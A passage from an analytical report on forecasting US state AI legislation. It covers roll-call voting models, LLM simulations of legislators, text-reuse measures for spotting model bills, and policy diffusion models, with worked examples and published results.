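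The data covered 4,447 bills and 1.8 million votes in Congress from 1997 to 2011. Guessing yes every time was right for 85% of votes. On bills held out of the fitting, the topic version was right for 89% of votes and the best phrase version for 90%, but another phrase method was right for only 82%. In a stricter test that used earlier months to predict the next three, the topic version was right for 87.0% and the phrase version for 88.1%.

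Those averages conceal bills on which a model barely improves on a simple rule, including two from 2009 and 2010. Gerrish and Blei's model, fitted to the whole session, matched 93.8% of votes on the Affordable Care Act. All 217 Republicans voted no and 276 of 311 Democrats voted yes, so a rule that every member follows the party would have matched 93.4%. The NASA Authorization Act of 2010 split both parties, with 185 of 249 Democrats and 119 of 173 Republicans in favor. The model matched 72% of those votes, the same as guessing yes for everyone.

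The test also covered only one two-year Congress at a time. In *Party Matters*, Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2018) trained models on data from 2005–2012 and predicted votes in the next two Congresses, leaving out near-unanimous bills. The table gives the percentage of votes the models predicted correctly. The text models use official summaries, except in the row for full bill text.

| Model | Same years, new bills | 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 |
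|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess yes | 68.3 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
| Summary only | 81.1 | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| Full bill text only | 81.5 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Sponsors' parties only | 80.9 | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Summary and sponsors' parties | 86.0 | 82.7 | 71.9 |

Models using a bill's full text predicted votes about as well as models using its summary within the training years, but by 2015–2016 they did worse than guessing yes on every vote. Kornilova and colleagues attribute this to control of the agenda. About 75% of bills that reach a vote have a sponsor from the majority party, so a model trained under one majority learns, for example, that health bills tend to be Democratic bills. When control changes, bills with the same words can come from the other party. Sponsors' parties carry over to later years better, but not reliably. In 2015–2016, when a conservative bloc split House Republicans, predictions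 based on sponsors' parties were worse than those based on summaries. The test also left out legislators who weren't in the training data, so it gives no evidence about newly elected members, who are numerous in state legislatures after November 2026.

### Simulating legislators with language models

Newer studies skip β and α and ask a language model to play each legislator. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2025; posted in 2024) simulated 432 members of the US House across the two Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023. Each simulated member had a profile drawn from Wikipedia, data on the district, a record of sponsored bills and 20 past votes. For each vote, the model considered the member's own judgment, the wishes of constituents and the party line. Simulated leaders voted first, and the other members could see those votes before deciding.

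Using GPT-4o mini and only 20% of the data for training, the simulation predicted 91.8% of votes correctly. An ideal-point model built on bill text got 80.9%, and the best rival got 86.5%. With 60% of the data for training, the best rival reached 91.7% and the simulation 92.1%. The simulation's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer past votes, which would help with new legislators. Li and colleagues don't report the accuracy of always guessing yes.

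The model, GPT-4o mini, may have read about many of the votes in the test, since OpenAI says its training data ends in October 2023. Li and colleagues checked for this by replacing names and bill numbers with random numbers, which lowered accuracy to 90.8%, and by swapping the names of members with different views, which lowered it to 90.1%. These results make it unlikely that the model simply recalled how a named member voted. But the checks left the bill's content in place, and a model that has read how the parties lined up on a bill can guess most of the votes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* describes this problem, in which text written after the forecast date contains information about the outcome even though the test question itself never appears in training. The Wikipedia profiles also date from March 2024, after many of the votes.

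Telling the model to disregard later events doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after a cutoff.

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, took more care over dates. They tested a Llama model on 47 important votes from 2024, the earliest held on 16 January, after the model's stated training cutoff. Their other model, Qwen, has no published cutoff. Each prompt described one member by name, age, country, national party and European group, among other details. To describe the proposal, they used the speeches that the groups' representatives gave before the vote, with names and parties removed.

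The best result across 27,770 individual votes was a weighted F1 score of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting the majority vote. This score balances false alarms against misses for each option (for, against and abstain) and weights the options by how common they are. In tests with a smaller model, using only the member's name scored 0.681, adding the national party raised this to 0.722, and using all the details together reached 0.728, so most of the model's information about the member came from the party.

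The model predicted too many votes in favor and almost no abstentions, and it did worst on groups at the far left and far right. When it wasn't assigned a role, it supported all but four of the 47 proposals. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews several such simulations and reports the same progressive default, along with sensitivity to the wording of prompts. A forecaster who used such a model on AI bills would probably underestimate the opposition. The forecast also has to wait until the last moment, because the speeches it uses aren't available until the debate takes place.

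The most recent work moves away from predicting real votes. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates committees, budget negotiations, lobbying and floor votes, but on 100 fictional bills. For members elected from districts, the researchers set the weights themselves, at 0.7 for the district's interests and 0.3 for the party's position. Such a simulation can test whether a theory of legislatures is internally consistent, but its results can't be checked against real votes. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) is tested against real data, but it predicts each member's ideal point, estimated from 1,000 votes, rather than the result of a future vote.

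### How legislators have voted on AI

Parinandi and colleagues studied which states adopt AI laws and, separately, how legislators vote on AI bills. For the vote analysis, they compared 32 final-passage roll calls on AI bills from 2019 to 2022 with all other state roll calls from about the same years. AI votes divided the parties less than the average vote did at first, but more by 2022. The trend is only just distinguishable from chance, and 32 roll calls over four years is a small sample.

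They also sorted the bills into two kinds. Consumer-protection bills safeguard people against misuse of AI or promote equal opportunity, like a Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition. The others mostly concern economic development, like a Utah bill for a partnership between universities and companies. On consumer-protection bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. More conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, even after accounting for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology made a consistent difference.

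A gap of that size matters when predicting individual votes but hardly affects predictions of the outcome. In a chamber of 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats, those rates would give about 90 yes votes.

The 84% may also be a poor guide to Republican-run states. Of the 18 consumer-protection bills that Parinandi and colleagues list, seven are from California and four from Illinois, and only Idaho's came from a Republican-controlled legislature. The estimate is therefore based almost entirely on how Republicans in the minority vote on bills that Democratic leaders bring forward, and it provides very little evidence about which AI bills Republican leaders would bring to a vote.

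The 2026 Illinois House vote on SB 315, the frontier-developer act, is a later test of the gap. The bill passed 110–0. Democrats hold 78 of the chamber's 118 seats, so at least 32 Republicans voted yes. If they had voted yes at an 84% rate, about five of those 32 would have voted no. One bill can't disprove an average, but the result shows that rules on AI companies don't always divide the parties, even four years after the period in which Parinandi and colleagues saw division growing.

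### Lopsided votes

Votes like that one are easy to forecast but nearly useless for placing legislators on a scale. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether a new legislator belongs at −1 or at +1. On the strict bill in the example, a liberal votes yes with probability 0.90 and a conservative with probability 0.02, so a single yes multiplies the odds in favor of the liberal position by about 39. On a popular bill with β = −0.5 and α = −4, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97, so a yes multiplies those odds by only 1.02. A no would shift the odds more, by a factor of about 2.7 toward the conservative position, but few legislators vote no. A unanimous vote doesn't help place anyone, because it fits equally well wherever the legislators sit.

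Researchers differ in how they handle such lopsided votes. NOMINATE excludes roll calls in which the minority is smaller than 2.5%. That rule would exclude the Illinois House vote and the US Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. It would keep the Illinois Senate's 52–5 vote and the Colorado Senate's 34–1 vote, though the Colorado minority is less than half a percentage point above the cutoff. Clinton and colleagues keep every roll call that isn't unanimous. This gave them 1,073 roll calls for the 1999–2000 House, compared with 871 for NOMINATE, and the extra votes helped them tell the most liberal Democrats apart.

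Whether a study includes near-unanimous bills also affects its published accuracy. Kornilova and colleagues left out the near-unanimous bills, about 42% of the total, which is one reason their accuracy figures look lower than those of Gerrish and Blei. With tallies like those in Illinois, always guessing yes would be right more than 90% of the time.

Few votes on AI bills are close, and if nearly every bill that reaches the floor passes easily, a forecaster also can't tell from the votes whether there is a separate AI dimension on which some conservatives and liberals agree. The forecaster then has to use general left–right scores and hope that they apply to AI.

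### Bills that never reach the floor

Voting models cover only bills that get a vote, and most don't. Kornilova and colleagues count close to 20,000 bills in a two-year session of Congress, while their test sets contained 360 contested bills for one Congress and 382 for the next. State bills are also far more likely to die before a floor vote than after one. Even a model that predicted every vote correctly would therefore miss most of the bills that fail.

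The missing votes also bias the scores. Leaders choose which bills come up, and they have little reason to schedule ones that would split their own party. Clinton (2012) used simulations to illustrate how this selection can stop estimated ideal points from reflecting legislators' real preferences. The Swiss National Council records every vote electronically, so no votes are missing for lack of a record of names, but bills that never come to a vote are still missing.

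Ideal points can still explain some of Congress's inaction. The US Senate needs 60 votes to end debate and two-thirds to override a veto. If current policy lies between the ideal points of the senators whose votes decide whether those thresholds are met, theory predicts that no proposal to change it will succeed. For the Senate of 1999–2000, Clinton and colleagues could estimate the position of the deciding senator on a veto override fairly precisely, but ten senators each had more than a 5% chance of being that person, and the most likely had a 12% chance. A forecaster could therefore estimate how far a bill would have to move but not whose vote would decide it. Applying this to AI also requires knowing where current AI policy falls on the same scale, and Congress has held few votes from which to estimate that.

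A bill can fail even when a voting model would predict a majority for it. Illinois's SB 3312 stalled in committee, but a model given its text and the legislators' scores might well have predicted a comfortable majority, since the AI act in SB 315 later passed both chambers with almost no opposition.

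## Text similarity: which bills copy which

Legislators and their staff are short of time, so they borrow wording from other states, earlier sessions and interest groups. Because bill texts are public, a computer can find the borrowed passages. If a passage keeps turning up in new states, a forecaster might infer that the rule it contains is spreading. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the similarity measures detect and what happens to the bills that contain the copied text.

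### Wording, subject and purpose

Text reuse is wording in one bill that also appears, exactly or nearly, in another. Bills can share a subject or a purpose without sharing wording. For example, one bill on chatbots might require them to disclose that they are machines, while another shields their makers from lawsuits. Two bills might both aim to protect job applicants from biased software, one through annual audits and the other through a right to sue.

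Researchers use different tools to compare bills by topic, purpose and wording. Topic models group bills by vocabulary. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) used one to sort the 1,804 bills in the ACLU and Brown collection into 12 topics. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) points out that topics are too broad to pick out a single rule. Gerrish and Blei's 64 topics, for example, averaged nearly 70 congressional bills each. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compares purposes by scoring how strongly an AI proposal emphasizes each of five goals, such as national security or civil rights. Text-reuse measures detect only matching passages.

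### From shared phrases to word meanings

The simplest measure counts the strings of consecutive words that two texts share. Journalists have used it to find copies of model bills, which are templates that an interest group, company or association writes for legislators to introduce. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, describes a system that scores a bill on a 100-point scale if it shares a keyword and a six-word string with a model bill. The score depends on the length of the longest shared string and on the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. Changing a single word breaks every string that contains it, so light editing can hide a copy.

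Smith-Waterman local alignment, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman devised in 1981 to compare genetic sequences, can match passages despite small changes in wording. It lines up two texts word by word, adds points for matching words, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and returns the passage with the highest total. Linder and colleagues give 3 points for a match, −2 for a mismatch and −3 for a gap. Researchers on an earlier project chose these values by testing them on 165 bills that experts had labeled by hand.

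Let M(i, j) be the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of one text and word j of the other. The program fills a grid of these scores using the rule

M(i, j) = max{ M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 3, M(i, j−1) − 3, 0 }

where s is 3 if the two words are the same and −2 if they differ. Adding s pairs the two words, and subtracting 3 leaves a gap in one text. The zero lets the program abandon a poor alignment and start again. Linder and colleagues also charge less for extending a gap than for opening one, because a drafter who inserts a long phrase has still made only one change.

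Two invented clauses differ by one word. The first is "A frontier developer shall publish a safety framework on its website", and the second has "may" instead of "shall".

| First clause | a | frontier | developer | shall | publish | a | safety | framework | on | its | website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clause | a | frontier | developer | may | publish | a | safety | framework | on | its | website |
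| Points | +3 | +3 | +3 | −2 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Running score | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 |

The score drops by two at the changed word and then rises to 28, compared with 33 for a perfect copy. The seven words after the change would score only 21 on their own, so the best alignment includes the words on both sides of it. But the changed text no longer requires a developer to publish a safety framework on its website; it only permits this, which a developer can already do without a law.

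Fuzzy sentence matching, which Pham and colleagues use, compares characters instead of words. It finds the part of the longer sentence that best matches the shorter one. The "may" sentence has 66 characters including spaces, and 62 of them match, in order, characters in the best-matching part of the "shall" sentence, for a score of 94%.

Embedding similarity is meant to account for meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Furnas, in *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, uses embeddings in the alignment score, so that swapping "Michigan" for "Ohio" lowers the score less than swapping "Michigan" for "denial". Furnas tested the method on tweets by members of Congress and their challengers, where it caught paraphrases that the ordinary version scored lower.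 For bills, Furnas suggests that exact matching may be the better choice because a change from "shall" to "may" matters so much. The two words appear in similar places in a sentence, so an embedding could treat them as near-synonyms and penalize the change less than exact matching would.

The next table applies the other measures to three edits of the "shall" clause. The exemption edit adds "unless it has fewer than 500 employees" to the end. The last row is cosine similarity, which compares how often each word occurs and ignores word order. "The state may sue the developer" and "the developer may sue the state" therefore have a cosine similarity of 1, a perfect match.

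| Measure | "may" replaces "shall" | "must" replaces "shall" | Exemption added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five-word strings that survive | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Smith-Waterman score, out of 33 | 28 | 28 | 33 |
| Fuzzy sentence match | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

None of the four measures distinguishes the edit that removes the duty from the one that keeps it. Three of them also give the maximum score to a copy that exempts small companies. An alignment shows which words differ, so a person can check them, but a count of high scores omits this check.

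Linder and colleagues show a New Jersey tax-credit bill that matches a Georgia bill with a score of 110, although New Jersey would pay the credit in five installments and Georgia in four.

### How well the scores find related bills

Linder and colleagues ran the largest validation, on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Aligning every pair would have taken too much computing, so they used a search engine to find the 500 bills most similar to each one and aligned only those, which produced about 225 million alignments. The median alignment score was 18, and only about 0.6% of pairs scored above 100, so strong matches between states are rare.

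They then checked the scores against three kinds of outside evidence. For one test they took 1,000 bills from tables that the National Conference of State Legislatures publishes, each listing bills on a particular subject. About 6% of the pairs came from the same table. Nearly all pairs scoring above 100 shared a table, so precision was very high, but they were a tiny share of all same-table pairs, so recall was close to zero. On a measure that combines precision and recall, alignment scored 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06, so alignment was only a little better than cosine similarity, which only compares word counts. The low recall is partly due to the test, since two bills in one table can propose quite different rules.

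Another test used a map of which states tended to follow which, inferred from 35 years of policy adoptions before 2008. When one state had regularly followed another, the total alignment score between their bills was about 46% higher.

The last test used Shor–McCarty ideal points to measure the ideological distance between sponsors for roughly 90 million pairs of bills. That distance made almost no difference to the similarity score of a typical pair. It made a large difference among the highest-scoring pairs, where the strongest matches came from ideologically close sponsors. Republican pairs were also more likely than Democratic pairs to score above 100 (0.66% against 0.43%), which suggests that a method based on copying will detect Republican proposals more readily.

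These results show that a high similarity score reliably identifies related bills, but not that it predicts whether a bill will become law. The test on state ties uses past adoptions to explain later copying, rather than using copying to predict adoption.

The data came from the Legislative Influence Detector, a tool for journalists and researchers that fellows in the Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) program built in 2015. According to DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, the tool searches 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model bills. Its main example is a 2015 Wisconsin bill to ban most abortions after the 19th week of pregnancy, which is almost identical to a 2012 Louisiana bill, apart from differences such as "16" for "sixteen". The match is striking, but one example doesn't give an error rate. The tool awards 2 points per matching word, and the team found decent matches only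 above a score of 100. Reaching 100 takes at least 50 matching words, compared with 34 under the scoring that Linder and colleagues use, so the two projects' scores are not directly comparable.

The detector can't match bills to a template that is kept private. Researchers have found two ways around this. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* uses nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from one business lobbying group. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (2016) presents LobbyBack, a program that finds clusters of similar bills and reconstructs the template they probably came from.

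### Interest groups as a source

If bills in ten states resemble each other, the states may be copying one another or all copying the same interest group. Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, tried to distinguish these explanations for limits on insurance coverage of abortion and for "stand your ground" self-defense laws. They compared each state's law with the other states' laws and with the interest group's model bill, then linked the state to whichever text its law most resembled. For both policies, the interest group was at the center of the network, not an early-adopting state.

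The clearest case of copying is Oklahoma's 2011 self-defense law. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) reports a cosine similarity of 0.948 between the law and a 2005 model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state legislators and corporate lobbyists that promotes limited government and free markets.

The finding has limits for forecasting. ALEC's model came after Florida had passed a similar law in early 2005, so a state that copied ALEC may have been following Florida indirectly. Garrett and Jansa also chose policies that interest groups were known to have promoted. They studied only enacted laws, so their results can't show how often copied bills fail.

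### AI bills and three templates

Pham and colleagues applied fuzzy matching to AI bills. They compared each sentence of at least ten words in three model bills against their collection. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences of a model bill matched it at 80% or more.

The human-resources software company Workday reportedly promoted the Workday template to legislators. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, published its Online Civil Rights Act in December 2023. ALEC finalized its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024.

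| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the matches are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

That is 25 matches, about 1.4% of the collection. The true number of copies is probably higher, because a bill that copied a single provision of two or three sentences would fall short of ten. Pham and colleagues also cut the 245 longest bills down to the passages around AI keywords, on average 23% of the original text, which could have removed copied sentences elsewhere in those bills.

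When the method does find a match, the comparison could show a forecaster which provisions a sponsor has already given up. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a US Senate bill from September 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence for sentence but omits its section on data security. In the Workday case, the news site The Record had found similar wording in six state bills in 2024. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of these, dropped one from Connecticut that fell below their threshold, and added one from Oklahoma.

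The dates make it hard to tell who copied whom. Three bills from 2023 match the Workday text, which became public only in March 2024. Pham and colleagues don't know whether legislators had seen it privately or whether the template borrowed from the bills. The other two templates raise the same doubt. Four of the Lawyers' Committee matches date from 2023, although the group published its text only in December of that year. ALEC's two matches from 2024 may also predate its August template, since most legislatures finish by summer. The study used the latest version of each bill, so amendments made after a template was published could explain some of these matches.

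Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocacy groups may help explain why the Workday matches fell from five to one. If so, people who notice copied text can react in ways that stop it from spreading.

Kim also compared the wording of state AI bills, but with one another instead of with templates. Most of the similarity was between bills from the same state, where legislators reintroduced old bills in new sessions or near-duplicates appeared in the same session. Bills in different states often used similar language about AI, but they seldom reused text from another state's earlier session. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference summary, makes the stronger claim that copying across states is rare and mostly limited to definitions.

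AI bills seldom contain copied text that a forecaster could use, with exceptions such as the wording shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers.

### Does copied wording predict a spreading rule?

The case for using copied wording as a forecast depends on four premises:

1. When two bills share long passages, one copied the other or both copied a common source.
2. The shared passages contain the rule itself.
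3. Each new copy shows that the rule has gained support in a new place.
4. Support of that kind leads to enactment often enough to matter.

If all four hold, counting copies should show which rules are on their way and where they will arrive next.

Stramp (2014), in *Understanding State Lawmaking*, used text alignment to trace a provision on transferring the guardianship of an adult who moves to another state. It appeared in 17 states, and nine adopted it within about five years. The common source was the Uniform Law Commission, a non-partisan body that drafts laws for the states. But Stramp picked the example from provisions that already had matches in many states, so it doesn't show how often a newly copied provision spreads. The provision was also a technical rule that few people would oppose, unlike a duty on AI companies.

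The premise that long matches come from copying is the safest of the four, although the template dates show that a match alone doesn't establish which text copied the other.

Shared passages often contain no rule, because much of a bill is boilerplate, standard legal language such as enacting clauses and effective dates. Linder and colleagues give the example of a New Jersey bill's opening formula. If a bill from another state began with the same 14 words, the match would score 42 points, about twice the average alignment score. To reduce this problem, they multiply each alignment's score by one minus the alignment's average similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen alignments. If that average were 0.5, the 42 points would fall to 21.

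Definitions are harder to discount because a standard definition of "artificial intelligence" is rare among bills in general, so an adjustment based on all bills might barely lower its similarity score. Yet two bills can open with the same definition and then impose opposite rules. If most copying between states consists of definitions, most matches show how legislators define AI but very little about how they intend to regulate it.

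Several copies of a text can come from the same state. The Workday template matched nine bills, but they came from only six states, and three were from Illinois. Reintroduced bills inflate the count further. The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group that supplied the detector's data, had long tracked legislators who reuse language from failed bills to speed up drafting, according to StateScoop's *Researchers develop new program for tracking influence in state bills*. A passage that returns every year in one state could reflect persistence or repeated failure. SB 3312 and the amended SB 315 in Illinois would also look like two copies, although they were one proposal by one senator. Counting states instead of bills removes most of this error.

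Most copied bills do not become law. USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic found 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied from model bills, and more than 2,100 of them became law, according to Business Wire. That is about 21%, lower than the average of over 30% for all state bills in *How Predictable is Your State?* The two figures cover different years and define bills differently, so they can't prove that copying hurts a bill's chances of passing. But they give no reason to raise the estimate of those chances just because a bill's text came from a template.

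The chance is even lower for AI bills. At MultiState's 2025 enactment rate of about 12%, two or three of the 20 state bills that match one of the three templates would become law. Pham and colleagues don't test whether matching a template changes a bill's chances, and 20 bills would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

Copying may also come too late to be an early signal. LSE (2016), a London School of Economics blog post on a study that used plagiarism software, reports that about 3% of a new law's text is borrowed in general. The share rises to 7% when the Supreme Court has upheld the earlier law, and to 21% when the federal appeals court covering the borrowing state has upheld it. If AI laws follow this pattern, most copying will happen after courts have upheld the first states' laws.

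States can reach similar rules separately, so a forecaster who tracks only copied sentences can miss a rule that is spreading. Non-binding guidance on AI in schools, which comes from education departments, shows both copying and separate agreement. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, compared documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Some states reproduced the model guidance of TeachAI, a non-profit organization, almost word for word, and 78% of the documents cited it. But data privacy and academic integrity each appeared in 97% of the documents, and Memon and colleagues link this agreement to existing laws that every state has to follow. The states' priorities had no relationship to their demographics, resources or party control.

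## Policy diffusion: models of how laws spread

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a policy makes adoption by another more or less likely. According to *Transnational diffusion*, a review of research on how policies cross borders, scholars agree that diffusion results from interdependence. Policies can also be similar for other reasons, as with state guidance on AI in schools, which came out alike partly because every state was working within the same existing laws. If Illinois would have passed its frontier-developer law in 2026 even without the California and New York laws, no diffusion took place, however similar the three texts are.

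### Influence or a shared cause

ChatGPT makes it hard to tell whether states are following one another on AI law or reacting separately to the same product and headlines. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and all 50 legislatures saw it at the same time. States had enacted one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of the committees that states set up to advise on AI. Either process would produce that growth.

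Laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) raise the same doubt. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) found that California, Texas and Virginia enacted the first ones in 2019 and that bills surged in 2024. These dates alone can't show whether later states copied the pioneers or reacted to cheap image generators. A five-year lag and then a rush looks more like a shared reaction, but policies that spread by copying also often spread slowly at first and then quickly.

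To test whether a policy is diffusing, researchers look at which states adopt it as well as when. If every state is reacting separately, its timing should depend on its own politics, wealth and legislative calendar. Other states' adoptions should improve the prediction only if the policy is diffusing. The test is imperfect because similar states tend to react to an event in similar ways, and one lobbyist may be working in several of them. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, say their own estimates have this problem and don't treat them as causal, but they think the patterns are still useful for predicting adoptions.

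That seems right as long as nothing happens to the laws in the states that went first. If a court strikes down California's law, a forecaster who thinks other states have been following California should lower the odds of similar laws elsewhere, while one who thinks they are all reacting to ChatGPT should change the forecast much less.

### Four mechanisms

Political scientists usually distinguish four ways one government's adoption of a policy can affect another's. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested all four on antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

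Learning means adopting a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn as the share of a state's population already living under a local rule of the same kind. Economic competition means weighing the business that a rule might drive away or attract. They measured it by dividing the population of nearby cities without the rule by the city's own population. If neither place had the rule, a town beside a city five times its size scored 5 and the city scored 0.2. Imitation means copying a government to resemble it, whatever the policy does. They measured it by whether the nearest larger city had already acted (for Oakland, San Francisco). Coercion means pressure from a higher level of government. Some states barred their cities from passing their own smoking rules, and the federal government pushed states to raise the drinking age by threatening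 to withhold highway money.

Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded soonest. Smaller cities learned less from other cities, worried more about losing business and imitated more. If these mechanisms also work between states, they imply different forecasts for an AI rule.

| Mechanism | What the next adopter reacts to | Forecast for an AI rule |
|---|---|---|
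| Learning | Evidence of how the rule worked | Few adoptions until results appear, then adoptions in any region for years |
| Competition | Companies or revenue that might move | Fewer adoptions if companies can leave, more if they want uniform rules |
| Imitation | The standing of the state that acted | Quick copies of a leading state, then few |
| Coercion | Money or law from above | Many adoptions at once, or a sudden stop |

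The text of the Illinois law appeared only a few months after California and New York signed theirs, too soon to know whether those laws had made AI safer. Learning from results is therefore an unlikely explanation, although legislators may have learned that such a bill can pass. Imitation fits the timing. Competition may also have helped, since a company that already complies in California pays little extra to follow similar rules in Illinois. Shipan and Volden concede that the mechanisms are hard to separate in practice, because a neighbor's smoking ban can prompt learning, imitation and competition at once.

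### Event history analysis

Most diffusion studies use event history analysis, which Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry first applied to the subject in a 1990 study of state lotteries. Mallinson and Jansa explain the method in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (2025). The data have one row for each state in each year, starting when the first state adopts. The outcome is 0 until the year a state adopts and 1 in that year, after which the state leaves the data. The states that remain are the risk set. A state that hasn't adopted when the study ends is right-censored, like a bill that is still pending.

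Maine adopted a lottery in 1974, ten years after New Hampshire, its only neighbor among the states. Utah has never adopted one. A few of their rows would look like this:

| State | Year | Adopted this year | Neighbors that had adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 1973 | 0 | 1 |
| Maine | 1974 | 1 | 1 |
| Utah | 1973 | 0 | 0 |
| Utah | 1974 | 0 | 0 |
| Utah | 1975 | 0 | 0 |

The hazard, h, is the probability that a state adopts in a given year if it has not done so before. The usual model is logistic:

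ln(h / (1 − h)) = a + bX + cN

- X stands for the state's internal traits, such as income or party control, and b for their effects.
- N is the number or share of neighbors that have already adopted, and c is the effect of those adoptions.
- a sets the baseline. Researchers often add terms for the years since the first adoption, so that the baseline can rise or fall over time.

In an example with invented numbers, a is −3.5, one-party control of the government adds 0.6, and each neighbor that has adopted the law adds 0.4. A state with neither one-party control nor a neighbor that has adopted has a hazard of 2.9%. A state with one-party control and two neighbors that have adopted has −3.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = −2.1, which gives a hazard of 10.9%.

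Berry and Berry's model of lottery adoption included both a state's own traits and its neighbors' adoptions, while earlier work had mostly tested one or the other. They found that neighbors' adoptions, electoral politics and poor state finances all made a state more likely to adopt a lottery. Many later studies also count states with similar politics as neighbors, even if they don't share a border.

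### From a hazard to a number of states

A small annual hazard is easier to interpret as a number of expected adoptions. Suppose three states have a rule and each of the other 47 has the same hazard h every year. The expected number of new adoptions within t years is 47 × (1 − (1 − h)ᵗ). The hazards in this table are invented.

| Annual hazard | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Chance of no adoption in year 1 |
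|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 5% | 2.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 | 9% |
| 15% | 7.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | under 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that states decide independently, whereas diffusion models assume that they influence one another. Suppose instead that the annual hazard is half a percentage point for every state that already has the rule, so it starts at 1.5% and grows. This gives roughly 5 new adoptions in five years and 17 in ten, compared with between 3 and 4 in five years and about 7 in ten at a constant 1.5%. Chance could easily produce the five-year difference of about two states, so early adoptions are weak evidence of whether states are influencing one another.

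Actual hazards for AI laws can fall far outside the range in the table. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) puts the number of states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes at 32 in January 2025 and 45 by 10 July, so 13 of the 18 remaining states (72%) acted in about six months. Six months later the total was 46, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*. Part of the slowdown is probably because few legislatures meet in the second half of the year, but the remaining states may also have had reasons not to act.

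### Networks inferred from past adoptions

An event history model needs a list of the states whose adoptions count as possible influences on a given state. Researchers have usually chosen these states themselves. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014) instead inferred them from the adoption dates of 187 policies, using NetInf, an algorithm that computer scientists designed for problems such as tracing how a news story spread between websites. The *American Political Science Review* published their conference paper, *Persistent Policy Pathways*, the next year.

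For each policy, the dates form a cascade, the order in which states adopted. NetInf then works in three steps:

1. It treats every earlier adopter as a possible source for each later one and gives more weight to short gaps. With the settings that Desmarais and colleagues chose, a two-year gap counts about 20 times as much as an eight-year gap.
2. It arranges each cascade as a tree, in which every later adopter branches off an earlier one. Only ties in the network can serve as branches.
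3. It adds ties to the network one at a time, each time choosing the tie that does most to explain all the cascades together. A state that followed Florida once adds little. A state that followed Florida within two years on 30 policies is likely to get a tie.

Desmarais and colleagues tried many settings and kept the ones that best predicted adoptions: 300 ties out of a possible 2,450, an average lag of two years, and 35 years of past adoptions. They built a separate network for each year from 1960 to 2009 using only earlier adoptions, but they chose the settings using data from the whole period.

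Only 10% to 20% of the inferred ties joined states that share a border. Florida was among the five most-followed states in nearly every five-year period, although earlier rankings of innovative states had placed it 12th or 13th. It was the first adopter less often than New York or California, but those two states usually didn't adopt the policies that Florida started, so only Florida's adoption could explain why other states followed.

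To check the network against outside evidence, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers from 1981 onward for laws described as "modeled after" another state's. The number of such stories about a state correlated at 0.70 with the number of states that followed it in the network. New York and California have about twice as many stories as any other state. Using a logarithmic scale reduces their effect on the correlation, which drops to about 0.50.

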